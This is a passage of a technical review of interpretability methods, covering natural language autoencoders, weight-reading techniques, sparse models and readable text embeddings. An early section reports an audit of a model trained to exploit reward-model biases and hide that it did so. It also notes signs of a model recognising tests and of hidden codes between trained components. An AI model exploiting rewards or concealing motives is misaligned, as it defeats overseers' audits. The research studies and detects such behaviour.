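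NLAs have also led to a discovery that researchers could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one conversation, the NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before any obvious cue. This suggested that some training prompts had been translated into English but their answers had been left in Russian, and the researchers then found training data like this.

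### Finding a hidden motivation

The main practical test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had given a hidden motive. They first trained it on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit those biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour.

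Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that with an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of its attempts at the audit. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could have drawn on knowledge of the invented documents stored in its own weights. However, an NLA for a later layer often mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which suggests that the explanations depend on what the activation contains.

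Tests on models with secret words help to separate the two sources. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses 12 models that learned to hint at a word such as "moon" without ever stating it. NLAs made for the original models, which had not learned any secret, named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. These NLAs' weights couldn't have contained the secret, although a verbaliser might guess it from hints in the text.

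In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) instead applied NLAs to the difference between the altered and original models' activations, and recovered the secret word for most of the altered models. If both models read the same text, the subtraction should remove much of what the hints alone contribute, so this is better evidence that the word came from the altered model.

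### Invented details and cost

NLA explanations often contain false details. The explanation for the rabbit couplet quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The researchers therefore advise users to look for repeated themes and check them by other methods.

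*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. A language model split each explanation into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For a text about a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, the explanation gave three wrong names. But the method checks claims only against the text, so it could count a correct claim about the model's plans as unsupported.

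Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims in the explanations stayed roughly level during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose as reconstruction improved, but the explanations also became more useful for answering questions about the text.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. Explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output, so researchers have to choose which positions to examine. Probes and sparse autoencoders take far less compute to run.

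### Identifying a vector without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that the false details reflect a basic problem with the reconstruction test. The test rewards a text for identifying an activation, whether or not the text describes it truthfully. Suppose an explanation mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case the claim about the decision could be false or missing without lowering the score.

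Researchers can also test an interpretation of a feature by changing the model's internal activity. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they can replace the feature for Texas with one for California, and the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento. If the original feature had not represented Texas, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento.

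The rabbit-to-mouse edit is such a test, so the objection doesn't apply to every NLA result. Šekrst and Geld accept this but point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also argue that independent checks are hardest to find for the claims that matter most, such as claims about hidden goals.

Anthropic reports, for example, that NLA explanations showed signs that a model recognised it was being tested in 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of real conversations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, and steering changed the rate in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld reply that a representation of artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way. The results show that the activations differ between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

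*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested how much the score depends on individual claims. Using a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. The explanations scored 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect reconstruction), and only about 2% of the changes lowered the score by more than 0.05. That 2% is a lower bound, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The score stayed high after paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend more on the gist of a text than on its particular facts.

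Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes in which false words carried information that the reconstructor used. A separately trained reconstructor barely responded to them. Translation into French might not expose such a code, because a wrong noun would usually become the equivalent wrong noun in French. The earlier tests on Claude are therefore weaker evidence against this kind of code than against one that depends on style or word order. But the clearest examples so far come from small artificial settings.

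### Two ways to reduce false claims

Dingeto's solution, RECAP, changes the model under study so that chosen facts are easier to read. During training, simple linear predictors try to recover these facts from an activation, and their error counts towards the model's loss:

total loss = next-token loss + w × predictor loss

In the artificial stories, new NLAs trained on the resulting models produced correct statements of the chosen facts almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. Dingeto then applied RECAP to Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text, with a chosen set of words. When an NLA's output included a claim that one of these words had appeared in the recent text, the claim was correct 44% of the time, compared with 6% without RECAP. RECAP hardly changed the model's next-token loss.

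More than half of the stated words were still wrong, and a linear probe read the same activations more accurately. Developers can therefore use the probe to check the NLA. Given a true and a false claim about the chosen words, the probe scored the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. But the check works only for facts that the developer chose in advance, and the ability fades within a few hundred steps of further training without the predictors. The model also may not use the information, since changing the activations barely affected its behaviour.

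Lek and colleagues instead changed how training rewards explanations. The usual reconstructor outputs a single vector, so useful information in an explanation may not reduce its error. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the explanation is "horizontal". This correctly rules out two of the four, but the remaining two point in opposite directions, so any prediction of length 1 has an average squared error of 2, the same as without the explanation.

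Their method, Flow-NLA, models the whole distribution of activations that fit an explanation. The reconstructor receives the explanation together with a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. If the true activation is (1, 0) and the noisy copy is (0.6, 0.6), the copy alone fits (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally well. "Horizontal" rules out the second, so it now earns a reward. Lek and colleagues repeat this at many noise levels and compare the result with ordinary NLAs that they trained themselves:

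| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, ordinary NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA made fewer false claims on all three models with little change in accuracy on these questions, though it was slightly worse at predicting how Qwen and Apertus would respond to a prompt. Most of its claims still lacked support in the text. The improvement came mainly from preventing the rise in false claims during reinforcement learning, so their share stayed near or below its level after the training on summaries. The new reward still favours any wording that makes the activation easier to predict, whether or not it is true.

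## Can the weights of a transformer be read directly?

Lenses, sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders start from activations, so they show what a model represents only on texts someone has tried. The weights are the fixed numbers that turn one activation into the next. They determine what the model would compute on any text, so someone who could read them might find a behaviour before any prompt had triggered it.

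A single weight connects one coordinate to another, so it is usually as hard to interpret as the coordinates are. Researchers therefore multiply weight matrices together until the product's inputs and outputs are both something readable, such as tokens.

### From matrices to tables of tokens

The simplest case is the transformer with no layers described earlier, whose scores are the dot products of embeddings and unembedding vectors. Here is an invented model with three tokens and two dimensions:

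| Token | Embedding | Unembedding |
|---|---|---|
| New | (2, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| York | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| is | (−1, −1) | (0, 2) |

Multiplying the two matrices gives a table that anyone can read:

| Current token | Score for "New" | Score for "York" | Score for "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| York | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| is | 2 | −2 | −2 |

After "New", the model gives "York" a probability of 98%. Rotating the space would change the vectors but not the scores, so the second table doesn't depend on the axes.

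Elhage and colleagues extend this to a model with one attention layer and no MLP or normalisation. If e_i is the embedding of the current token and e_j that of an earlier one, each attention head involves two products of matrices:

how strongly the head attends from i to j: e_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) e_j

what attending to j adds to the next-token scores: W_U (W_O W_V) e_j

W_Q and W_K produce the query and key vectors, W_V and W_O carry information from one position to the other, and W_U is the unembedding. The first product, the QK circuit, determines which positions the head attends to, and the second, the OV circuit, determines what it copies from them. Applying each product to every token in the vocabulary gives two more tables like the one above.

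Large entries in these tables often make sense. For example, the tokenizer may split "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when no space comes before it. In one-layer models, some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the score of "alph". By one statistical measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model mostly copied tokens in this way.

The tables also explain some mistakes. Suppose a head learns both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". When the current token is "in" or "at", the head attends to "keep", which makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely. Because the second table doesn't depend on the current token, the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors by reading the weights.

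However, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each table 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database. They fully understand the algorithm, but nobody can hold the contents in their head. In deeper models, heads also take the outputs of earlier heads as input, which adds more paths to multiply out. Paths through an MLP layer can't be multiplied out in this way, because its neurons apply a nonlinear function.

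### Word lists for every weight vector

Each MLP neuron still has an input vector, which determines when it activates, and an output vector, which it adds to the residual stream. In the three-token model, suppose both are (1, 0). The input vector's dot products with the embeddings are 2 for "New", 0 for "York" and −1 for "is", so the neuron responds to "New". The output vector's dot product with the unembeddings is highest for "York", so the neuron makes "York" more likely after "New".

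In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022), Dar, Geva and colleagues apply this idea to all the weights of GPT-2, including the attention heads. This amounts to using the logit lens on weights instead of activations, so it needs no input text. They found heads that relate words by gender or geography, and neurons related to months or the media. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews, the changes in many of the weights projected to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence".

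The example neurons were selected from the roughly 5% whose two lists of top 100 words overlapped by at least 15%, so they are weak evidence about a typical neuron. The 5% figure isn't an estimate of how many neurons are interpretable, because a neuron that turns "New" into "York" is readable but its two lists could have no words in common.

Comparing models is a better test. Dar and colleagues took two BERT models trained from different random weights, projected both onto the vocabulary and matched their layers by correlation. Each layer tended to match the layer at the same depth in the other model, but without the projection the matches looked random. The vocabulary can therefore serve as a shared set of axes, though a rough one. They also passed activations from a larger GPT-2 through the vocabulary into the last layers of a smaller GPT-2 that could classify film reviews. The combined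 model reached about 70% accuracy in 3 of 11 runs, and the other eight did no better than guessing, which gets 50%.

The method assumes that a list of words can approximate a weight vector's meaning. This assumption is less likely to hold in early layers, and it fails for quantities such as the character count that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to break lines.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) doesn't start from neurons. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

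W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far its input points along v, multiplies that amount by σ and writes the result along u. The v's are mutually perpendicular, as are the u's, and the parts are ordered by strength. A researcher can project each u and v onto the vocabulary. *Beyond Components* uses such parts to separate several functions inside a single attention head or MLP, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes them as a replacement for trained tools such as sparse autoencoders.

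SVD has two weaknesses. When two parts are equally strong, it can't tell them apart from mixtures of the two. For example, suppose a matrix triples its input:

| Parts | What each part reads and writes |
|---|---|
| First solution | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Second solution | (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) |

Both solutions add up to the same matrix, so SVD can return either one, even if (1, 0) means "dog" and (0, 1) means "French" as in the first. When the strengths are nearly equal, a little noise in the weights can also keep SVD from returning the first. SVD also can't return more parts than the matrix has dimensions, so it can't separate all the features of a model that uses superposition.

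*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) finds that singular vectors match the known features of a toy model. But it warns that some singular vectors in real models may instead follow directions that many features share because the activations lie in a narrow cone.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a sparser one. It has the same structure as a sparse autoencoder, but *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that it learns to imitate the layer's computation instead of reconstructing an activation. Its latents are computed from the layer's input, and their directions add up to an estimate of the layer's output.

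An attribution graph shows how these latents influence one another on one prompt. To make the influences add up, researchers hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. Everything between two latents is then a single matrix J, and the effect of latent s on a later latent t is

attribution = z_s × (enc_t · J dec_s)

Here z_s is the strength of s, dec_s is the direction it writes along, and enc_t is the direction t reads along. Suppose z_s is 2, dec_s is (1, 0.5), enc_t is (0.5, 1), and J changes nothing. The dot product is 1, so s adds 2 to the input of t. The exact input to t is the sum of all such contributions plus any fixed bias. Researchers then remove the weak links and try to follow the rest from the prompt to the answer.

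The transcoder's output always differs from the real layer's. If the layer outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder outputs (2.5, 1.2), the error is (0.5, −0.2). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that the attribution graph includes this error as an extra node, which makes the graph's output match the model's exactly. But the node is unexplained, and its value changes with every prompt. An attribution graph therefore describes one computation, not the weights in general. It also treats the attention patterns as fixed, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did.

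Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents, so sparse autoencoders may not be needed to find sparse circuits. Neurons are part of the model, so using them introduces no reconstruction error.

### Large weights that do nothing useful

Transcoders also let us describe the weights without a prompt. The dot product of one latent's output direction with another's input direction is a "virtual weight", a fixed measure of how strongly the first latent would affect the second. But large virtual weights can be misleading, as Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) show in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

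Researchers trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out the weights for every connection between tokens, positions, latents and output scores. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to an output was to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still outputs the right continuation, such as the final "E" in "ACETYLCHOLINE", because other paths outweigh this one.

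The three-token model shows how such weights arise. With only two dimensions, the scores after "is" have to equal negative half the sum of the scores after "New" and "York", so they can't be set independently. Turner's model has the same kind of constraint, because it represents 4,096 tokens in 256 dimensions. Training gets the scores for frequent combinations right and leaves arbitrary scores for those that never occur, since these add little to the training loss.

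Turner and colleagues therefore ranked the virtual weights by how much each one changes the output on real text. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, from about 3.3. This is good evidence that most of the connections hardly matter, but the rest are still too many to read. Multiplying out the connections had turned 2.9 million parameters into 331 million virtual weights. Turner and colleagues estimate that preserving even 90% of the total benefit would take 2.43% of these, or about 8 million, nearly three times the original number of parameters. They suspect that a better set of basic parts would help more than a better ranking.

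### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into simpler parts. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, a method from 2025, writes all of a model's weights as a sum of components. It trains the components to be simple and to add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. To decide which components are needed, it estimates each one's effect on the output, called its attribution. Each component takes as much memory as the whole model, so the method doesn't scale.

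Stochastic parameter decomposition, also from 2025, splits each matrix separately into parts that read along one direction and write along another, as in SVD. To check which parts an input needs, it removes random amounts of the others. The latest version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. It writes each matrix as

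W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. Unlike in SVD, there can be more parts than dimensions, and the directions don't have to be perpendicular. Training works as follows:

1. A second network gives every part an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token.
2. The method multiplies each part by a number between g and 1. A part with g = 1 stays as it is, while a part with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or disappear.
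3. The loss penalises any change this makes to the model's output, both for random multipliers and for those that an optimiser has selected to do the most damage.
4. Further terms keep the importances low and favour parts that few inputs need.

This can settle the choice that SVD left open. Suppose the matrix that triples its input only receives (1, 0) or (0, 1) in practice. The first solution needs one part for each input and the second needs two, so training tends toward the first.

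The damaging multipliers prevent parts that cancel each other out from being wrongly labelled unnecessary. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both would count as unnecessary in a simpler test. Removing only one changes the output, so both must count as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. They found about 10,000 parts in use, with an average of 205 needed per token. Many parts have a clear role. One, for example, responds to the word "it". When they allowed VPD up to eight times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while transcoders used nearly all the latents available to them. VPD therefore seems to avoid the splitting that affects sparse autoencoders.

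The most useful results concern attention, which transcoders leave unexplained. In one layer, a single pair of parts, one for queries and one for keys, makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution stopped all of these heads from doing so. Studying one head at a time would reveal only part of this mechanism.

The decomposition is far from perfect. With only the important parts switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off for importance. The original model had reached that level after about a tenth of its training. In an adversarial search for damaging multipliers, the model still produced partly sensible text after 20 optimisation steps, but after 160 its predictions did not resemble the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness isn't desirable, but these results mean that the "unnecessary"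 parts can still matter a lot in some combinations. VPD needed fewer parts than transcoders for the same accuracy, but this advantage disappeared when both were trained and tested on the same objectives.

The largest model studied this way so far is Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) ties each part of a weight matrix to the activation features it reads or writes, and trains the parts to reproduce what happens at that matrix. The method recovered the mechanism for the Mary-and-John sentences that researchers also use to test sparse autoencoders. Training at one matrix takes much less compute than running the whole model, but it is a weaker test because later layers can amplify a small error. The parts also inherit any mistakes in the activation features.

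### Models with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are easier to read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights during training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages training from spreading a concept over many neurons.

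They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other neuron and channel was held at its average value. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient for these tasks.

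The circuit for quotes has only 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quote of either kind. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second.
3. The copied value raises the score of the matching closing quote.

This circuit has the same division between where a head looks and what it copies, but a person can check every weight in it. Its main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, so Gao and colleagues think they could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

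Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did. Such lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use a similar method.

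A small circuit isn't always faithful to the full model, though. Drori (2026) replicated the main results on simple stories, but argues in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* that searching for the smallest circuit can produce misleading ones. Some circuits behaved very differently from the full model on inputs only slightly different from those used to find them. Gao's bracket test is less open to this objection, because it caused errors in the full model.

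Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task at all. They removed one MLP weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule for where the predictions changed, such as near "called" or "shouted". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect while covering no more than half of the text, and to do so reliably on new text:

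| Model | Nonzero weights with a good rule |
|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Part of this gap may come from measurement, because single weights in dense models have smaller effects, which are harder to distinguish from noise. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does. Even in the best model, 85% of nonzero weights have no short description that passes the test.

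The main obstacle is the compute required. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that developers still struggle to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains sparse versions of a model with about 416 million parameters, but even the sparsest has 90% of its weights set to zero, which leaves about 42 million.

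Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they also used a sparse model to help explain a dense one. They trained the two to work in parallel, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quote, changed the quote signal in the sparse model to "single" and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar edit meant to make the model end a line with a colon had a weaker effect. For the largest models, they suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal, because explaining everything the model does would take too much compute.

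## Can text embeddings be built with dimensions people can read?

Developers can also design text embeddings to be readable from the start, and the oldest way is to count words. In a bag-of-words vector, each coordinate is the number of times one word from a fixed vocabulary occurs in the text. Each coordinate is labeled with its word, so anyone can see which words make two texts match.

But word counts treat synonyms as unrelated words. "The film was superb" and "The movie was excellent" share only "the" and "was", so their vectors are no more alike than those of "The film was superb" and "The soup was cold". Keyword search has the same weakness, which is why BM25 failed the LIMIT test once "spectacles" replaced "glasses". Word counts also ignore word order, so "The dog bit the postman" and "The postman bit the dog" get the same vector.

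### Learned word weights

SPLADE, which Thibault Formal and colleagues introduced in 2021, keeps one coordinate per word but lets a neural network choose the values. It uses the part of BERT that predicts missing words. If s_ij is BERT's score for vocabulary word j at position i of the text, the later versions of SPLADE give word j the weight

w_j = max_i log(1 + max(0, s_ij))

Suppose the highest scores in a text about spectacles are 1.7 for "glasses", 0.5 for "optician" and −3 for "soup". The weights are then 0.99, 0.41 and 0, so the text matches a search for "glasses" even though it doesn't contain the word. Training rewards the right search results, and a penalty pushes most weights to zero.

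A person can still read a single value, though less reliably than a count. A weight on "glasses" could come from a text about eyewear or drinks. Training also rewards good rankings, whether or not a person would agree with the weights.

### Answers to yes-or-no questions

A coordinate can stand for a question instead of a word. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, had a language model answer a list of yes-or-no questions about a text and recorded each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0. Here is an invented example with five questions:

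| Question | "The dog bit the postman" | "The postman bit the dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention an animal? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention someone's job? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it describe an injury? | 1 | 1 |
| Is it a question? | 0 | 0 |
| Does a person get hurt? | 1 | 0 |

The dot product is 3, the number of questions answered "yes" for both sentences, and the cosine is 3/√(4 × 3), or about 0.87. Each value can be read by itself, and the two vectors differ only on the last question. Without that question they would be identical, so the method depends on having the right questions.

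Benara and colleagues chose their questions for a single task, predicting the brain activity of three people as they listened to stories. They asked GPT-4 for questions in six ways and got 674. A regression that sets most of its weights to zero then reduced the list to 29. For one listener, predictions from the answers to those 29 questions had an average correlation of 0.122 with the measured activity, compared with 0.118 for a readable 985-number embedding that neuroscientists had designed for this purpose. Across all three listeners, the full list of 674 questions did about 5% better than BERT and 7% worse than the best of several Llama models.

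A general-purpose embedding needs questions that separate all kinds of text. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, generate them by contrast:

1. Group a large collection of texts into clusters, using an ordinary embedding model.
2. Show a language model some texts from one cluster, some from neighbouring clusters and some random ones, and ask for questions whose answer is "yes" only for the first group.
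3. Try each question on further texts and subtract the share of "yes" answers outside the cluster from the share inside it.
4. Keep the questions with the highest scores and drop near-duplicates.

They illustrate the second step with whales and dolphins. The answer to "Does it live in water?" is also yes for sharks, and the answer to "Is it a mammal?" is also yes for giraffes, but the answer to "Does it use echolocation?" is yes only for whales and dolphins among the animals shown. The full procedure produced 9,614 questions.

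Sun and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4o-mini to answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million web passages would cost $244,551 at 2024 prices. Instead, they had it answer each question for only 1,000 texts, then trained a small classifier per question to predict the answer from an ordinary embedding. This reduced the total to about $41. Because the classifiers' only input is that embedding, their answers can't add information about the text that the embedding lacks.

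### Broad and narrow questions

Even readable coordinates are hard to use when there are thousands of them. In the usual tests of sentence similarity, two sentences shared an average of 449 "yes" answers under this method, which is too many for a person to read to understand one score.

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) arrange the questions in four levels. They divide the texts into 40 clusters, split each cluster into five, and repeat the split twice. They then use the same contrastive method to generate questions for the clusters at every level. To link the levels, they turn the questions into statements and use a natural language inference model to find the broader statement that each narrow one most probably entails. For example, a question about species of flies is linked to one about insects.

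A user can calculate similarity with the narrow questions but read the broad ones, which merges many shared answers into a few. Alternatively, a user can calculate with a shorter list:

| Level | Questions | Similarity | Clustering | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 861 | 74.3 | 32.6 | 16.7 |
| 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 36.9 | 27.3 |
| 4 (narrowest) | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |

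The scores are averages on standard benchmarks, where higher is better. Going from level 3 to level 4 quadruples the number of questions but barely improves the similarity score. The search score improves more, presumably because a query often depends on a detail that few broad questions cover.

Replacing narrow questions with broad ones can make the explanation less accurate. For many pairs of levels, the inference model classified only a little over two-thirds of the narrow questions as entailing their broad partners. In one example from Oda and colleagues, "Is the information presented in a clinical or educational context?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?" For an algebra lesson, that replacement would change the answer from "yes" to "no".

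### Similarity to anchor texts

*LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) replaces the questions with a few hundred real texts, called anchors. Each coordinate is the cosine between the new text's embedding and one anchor's embedding, both from an ordinary embedding model. The method selects varied anchors from 6.8 million texts by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds a text far from all those already chosen.

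For example, the title of a paper on recognising names in morphologically rich languages scores 0.76 with an anchor about extracting names and relations, and 0.36 with an anchor about antennas. A person can trace each value to a particular anchor text, but the value doesn't show in what way the title and the anchor are alike. The 0.76 score might reflect the topic, the academic style or both.

LDIR puts the landmarks described earlier into practice. If the ordinary model's vectors have length 1, the LDIR vector is Ae, where e is the text's ordinary embedding and the rows of A are the embeddings of the anchors. This map is linear, so it can preserve much of the original geometry, including any failure to reflect negation or quantity. The choice of anchors matters less as their number grows. Random anchors did worse than anchors chosen by farthest point sampling in small sets, but matched them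 at 800.

Wang and colleagues tried to make the values more specific by using four encoders, trained separately on grammar, similarity, sentiment and inference. With 200 anchors for each encoder, this version averaged 61.4 on three similarity datasets, compared with about 81 for the standard version with 200 anchors.

### Groups of numbers for aspects of meaning

A less demanding approach is to name groups of coordinates. *SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) divides a 384-number embedding into 15 groups of 16 numbers, plus a remainder of 144. Most groups stand for an aspect of meaning, such as negation, quantity, named entities or semantic roles (who does what to whom). The paper's model, S3BERT, produced the earlier similarity score for two and three men singing.

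The training signal comes from graphs that represent the meaning of a sentence, with its events, participants and relations. Existing formulas compare two such graphs on one aspect and give a score M_k. If F_k and F′_k are the two sentences' groups for aspect k, the loss is

average over k of [M_k − β_k cos(F_k, F′_k)]² + [original similarity − new similarity]²

where β_k is a learned scale. The first term gives each group its meaning. The second keeps the overall similarity close to that of the original embedding model, SBERT, and lets the remainder hold whatever the graphs miss. Producing graphs for the training sentences took about three weeks on one graphics card, but the finished model doesn't need them. Opitz and Frank report that S3BERT keeps SBERT's accuracy and speed.

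The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the dot products of their corresponding groups, so a similarity score splits exactly into named parts and a remainder. But one of the 16 numbers for negation means nothing on its own, because training leaves the axes within each group arbitrary. Even all 16 together can be interpreted only by comparing them with another sentence's 16, which can show that the two sentences agree about negation but not whether either contains any.

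### Mixtures of senses

Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025), in *iBERT*, give every token eight fixed vectors, called senses, whatever the context. A transformer reads the sentence and decides how much each sense of each token contributes at each position:

vector at position i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij c_ℓ(token j)

Here c_ℓ(token j) is sense ℓ of the token at position j, and α_ℓij is its weight. The simplest version averages over positions to get the sentence embedding, which is therefore a sum of eight parts, one for each sense number. A user can inspect or delete a part but can't interpret the coordinates within it.

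These senses can represent features other than dictionary meanings, such as writing style. Anand and colleagues trained the model to recognise writing style and looked for the sense that was most active for each style. One sense was most active for humour, sarcasm and metaphor, and another for misspellings and missing capitals. Trained on the same data, a version of iBERT scored 38.3% on a test of style representation, compared with 31.6% for an ordinary BERT. But that version scored slightly lower than BERT on recognising texts by the same author, 58.2 against 60.6.

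### What readability costs

Several of these methods share the same benchmarks. This table gives averages over seven similarity datasets, six search datasets and seven clustering datasets, as reported by Wang and colleagues and Oda and colleagues:

| Embedding | Numbers per text | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| BM25 | no fixed vector | not tested | 43.2 | not tested |
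| Questions in the style of Benara and colleagues | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| Questions from Sun and colleagues | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| Narrowest questions from Oda and colleagues | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| AnglE, an ordinary embedding | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |

This version of LDIR uses AnglE as its encoder, so comparing the last two rows shows what is lost by replacing a vector with its similarities to 500 anchors. The question-based embeddings are fairly close to AnglE on similarity and clustering but far behind on search. The gap is widest on searches for specific facts. On SciFact, the collection of scientific abstracts, the embeddings built from the narrowest questions scored 25.4, while BM25 scored 68.7 by matching words.

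Questions and keywords can complement each other, though. In a small search test by Benara and colleagues, BM25 scored 0.77 and 2,000 questions scored 0.45, but the two together scored 0.80. (A score of 1 would mean that the right document always came first.)

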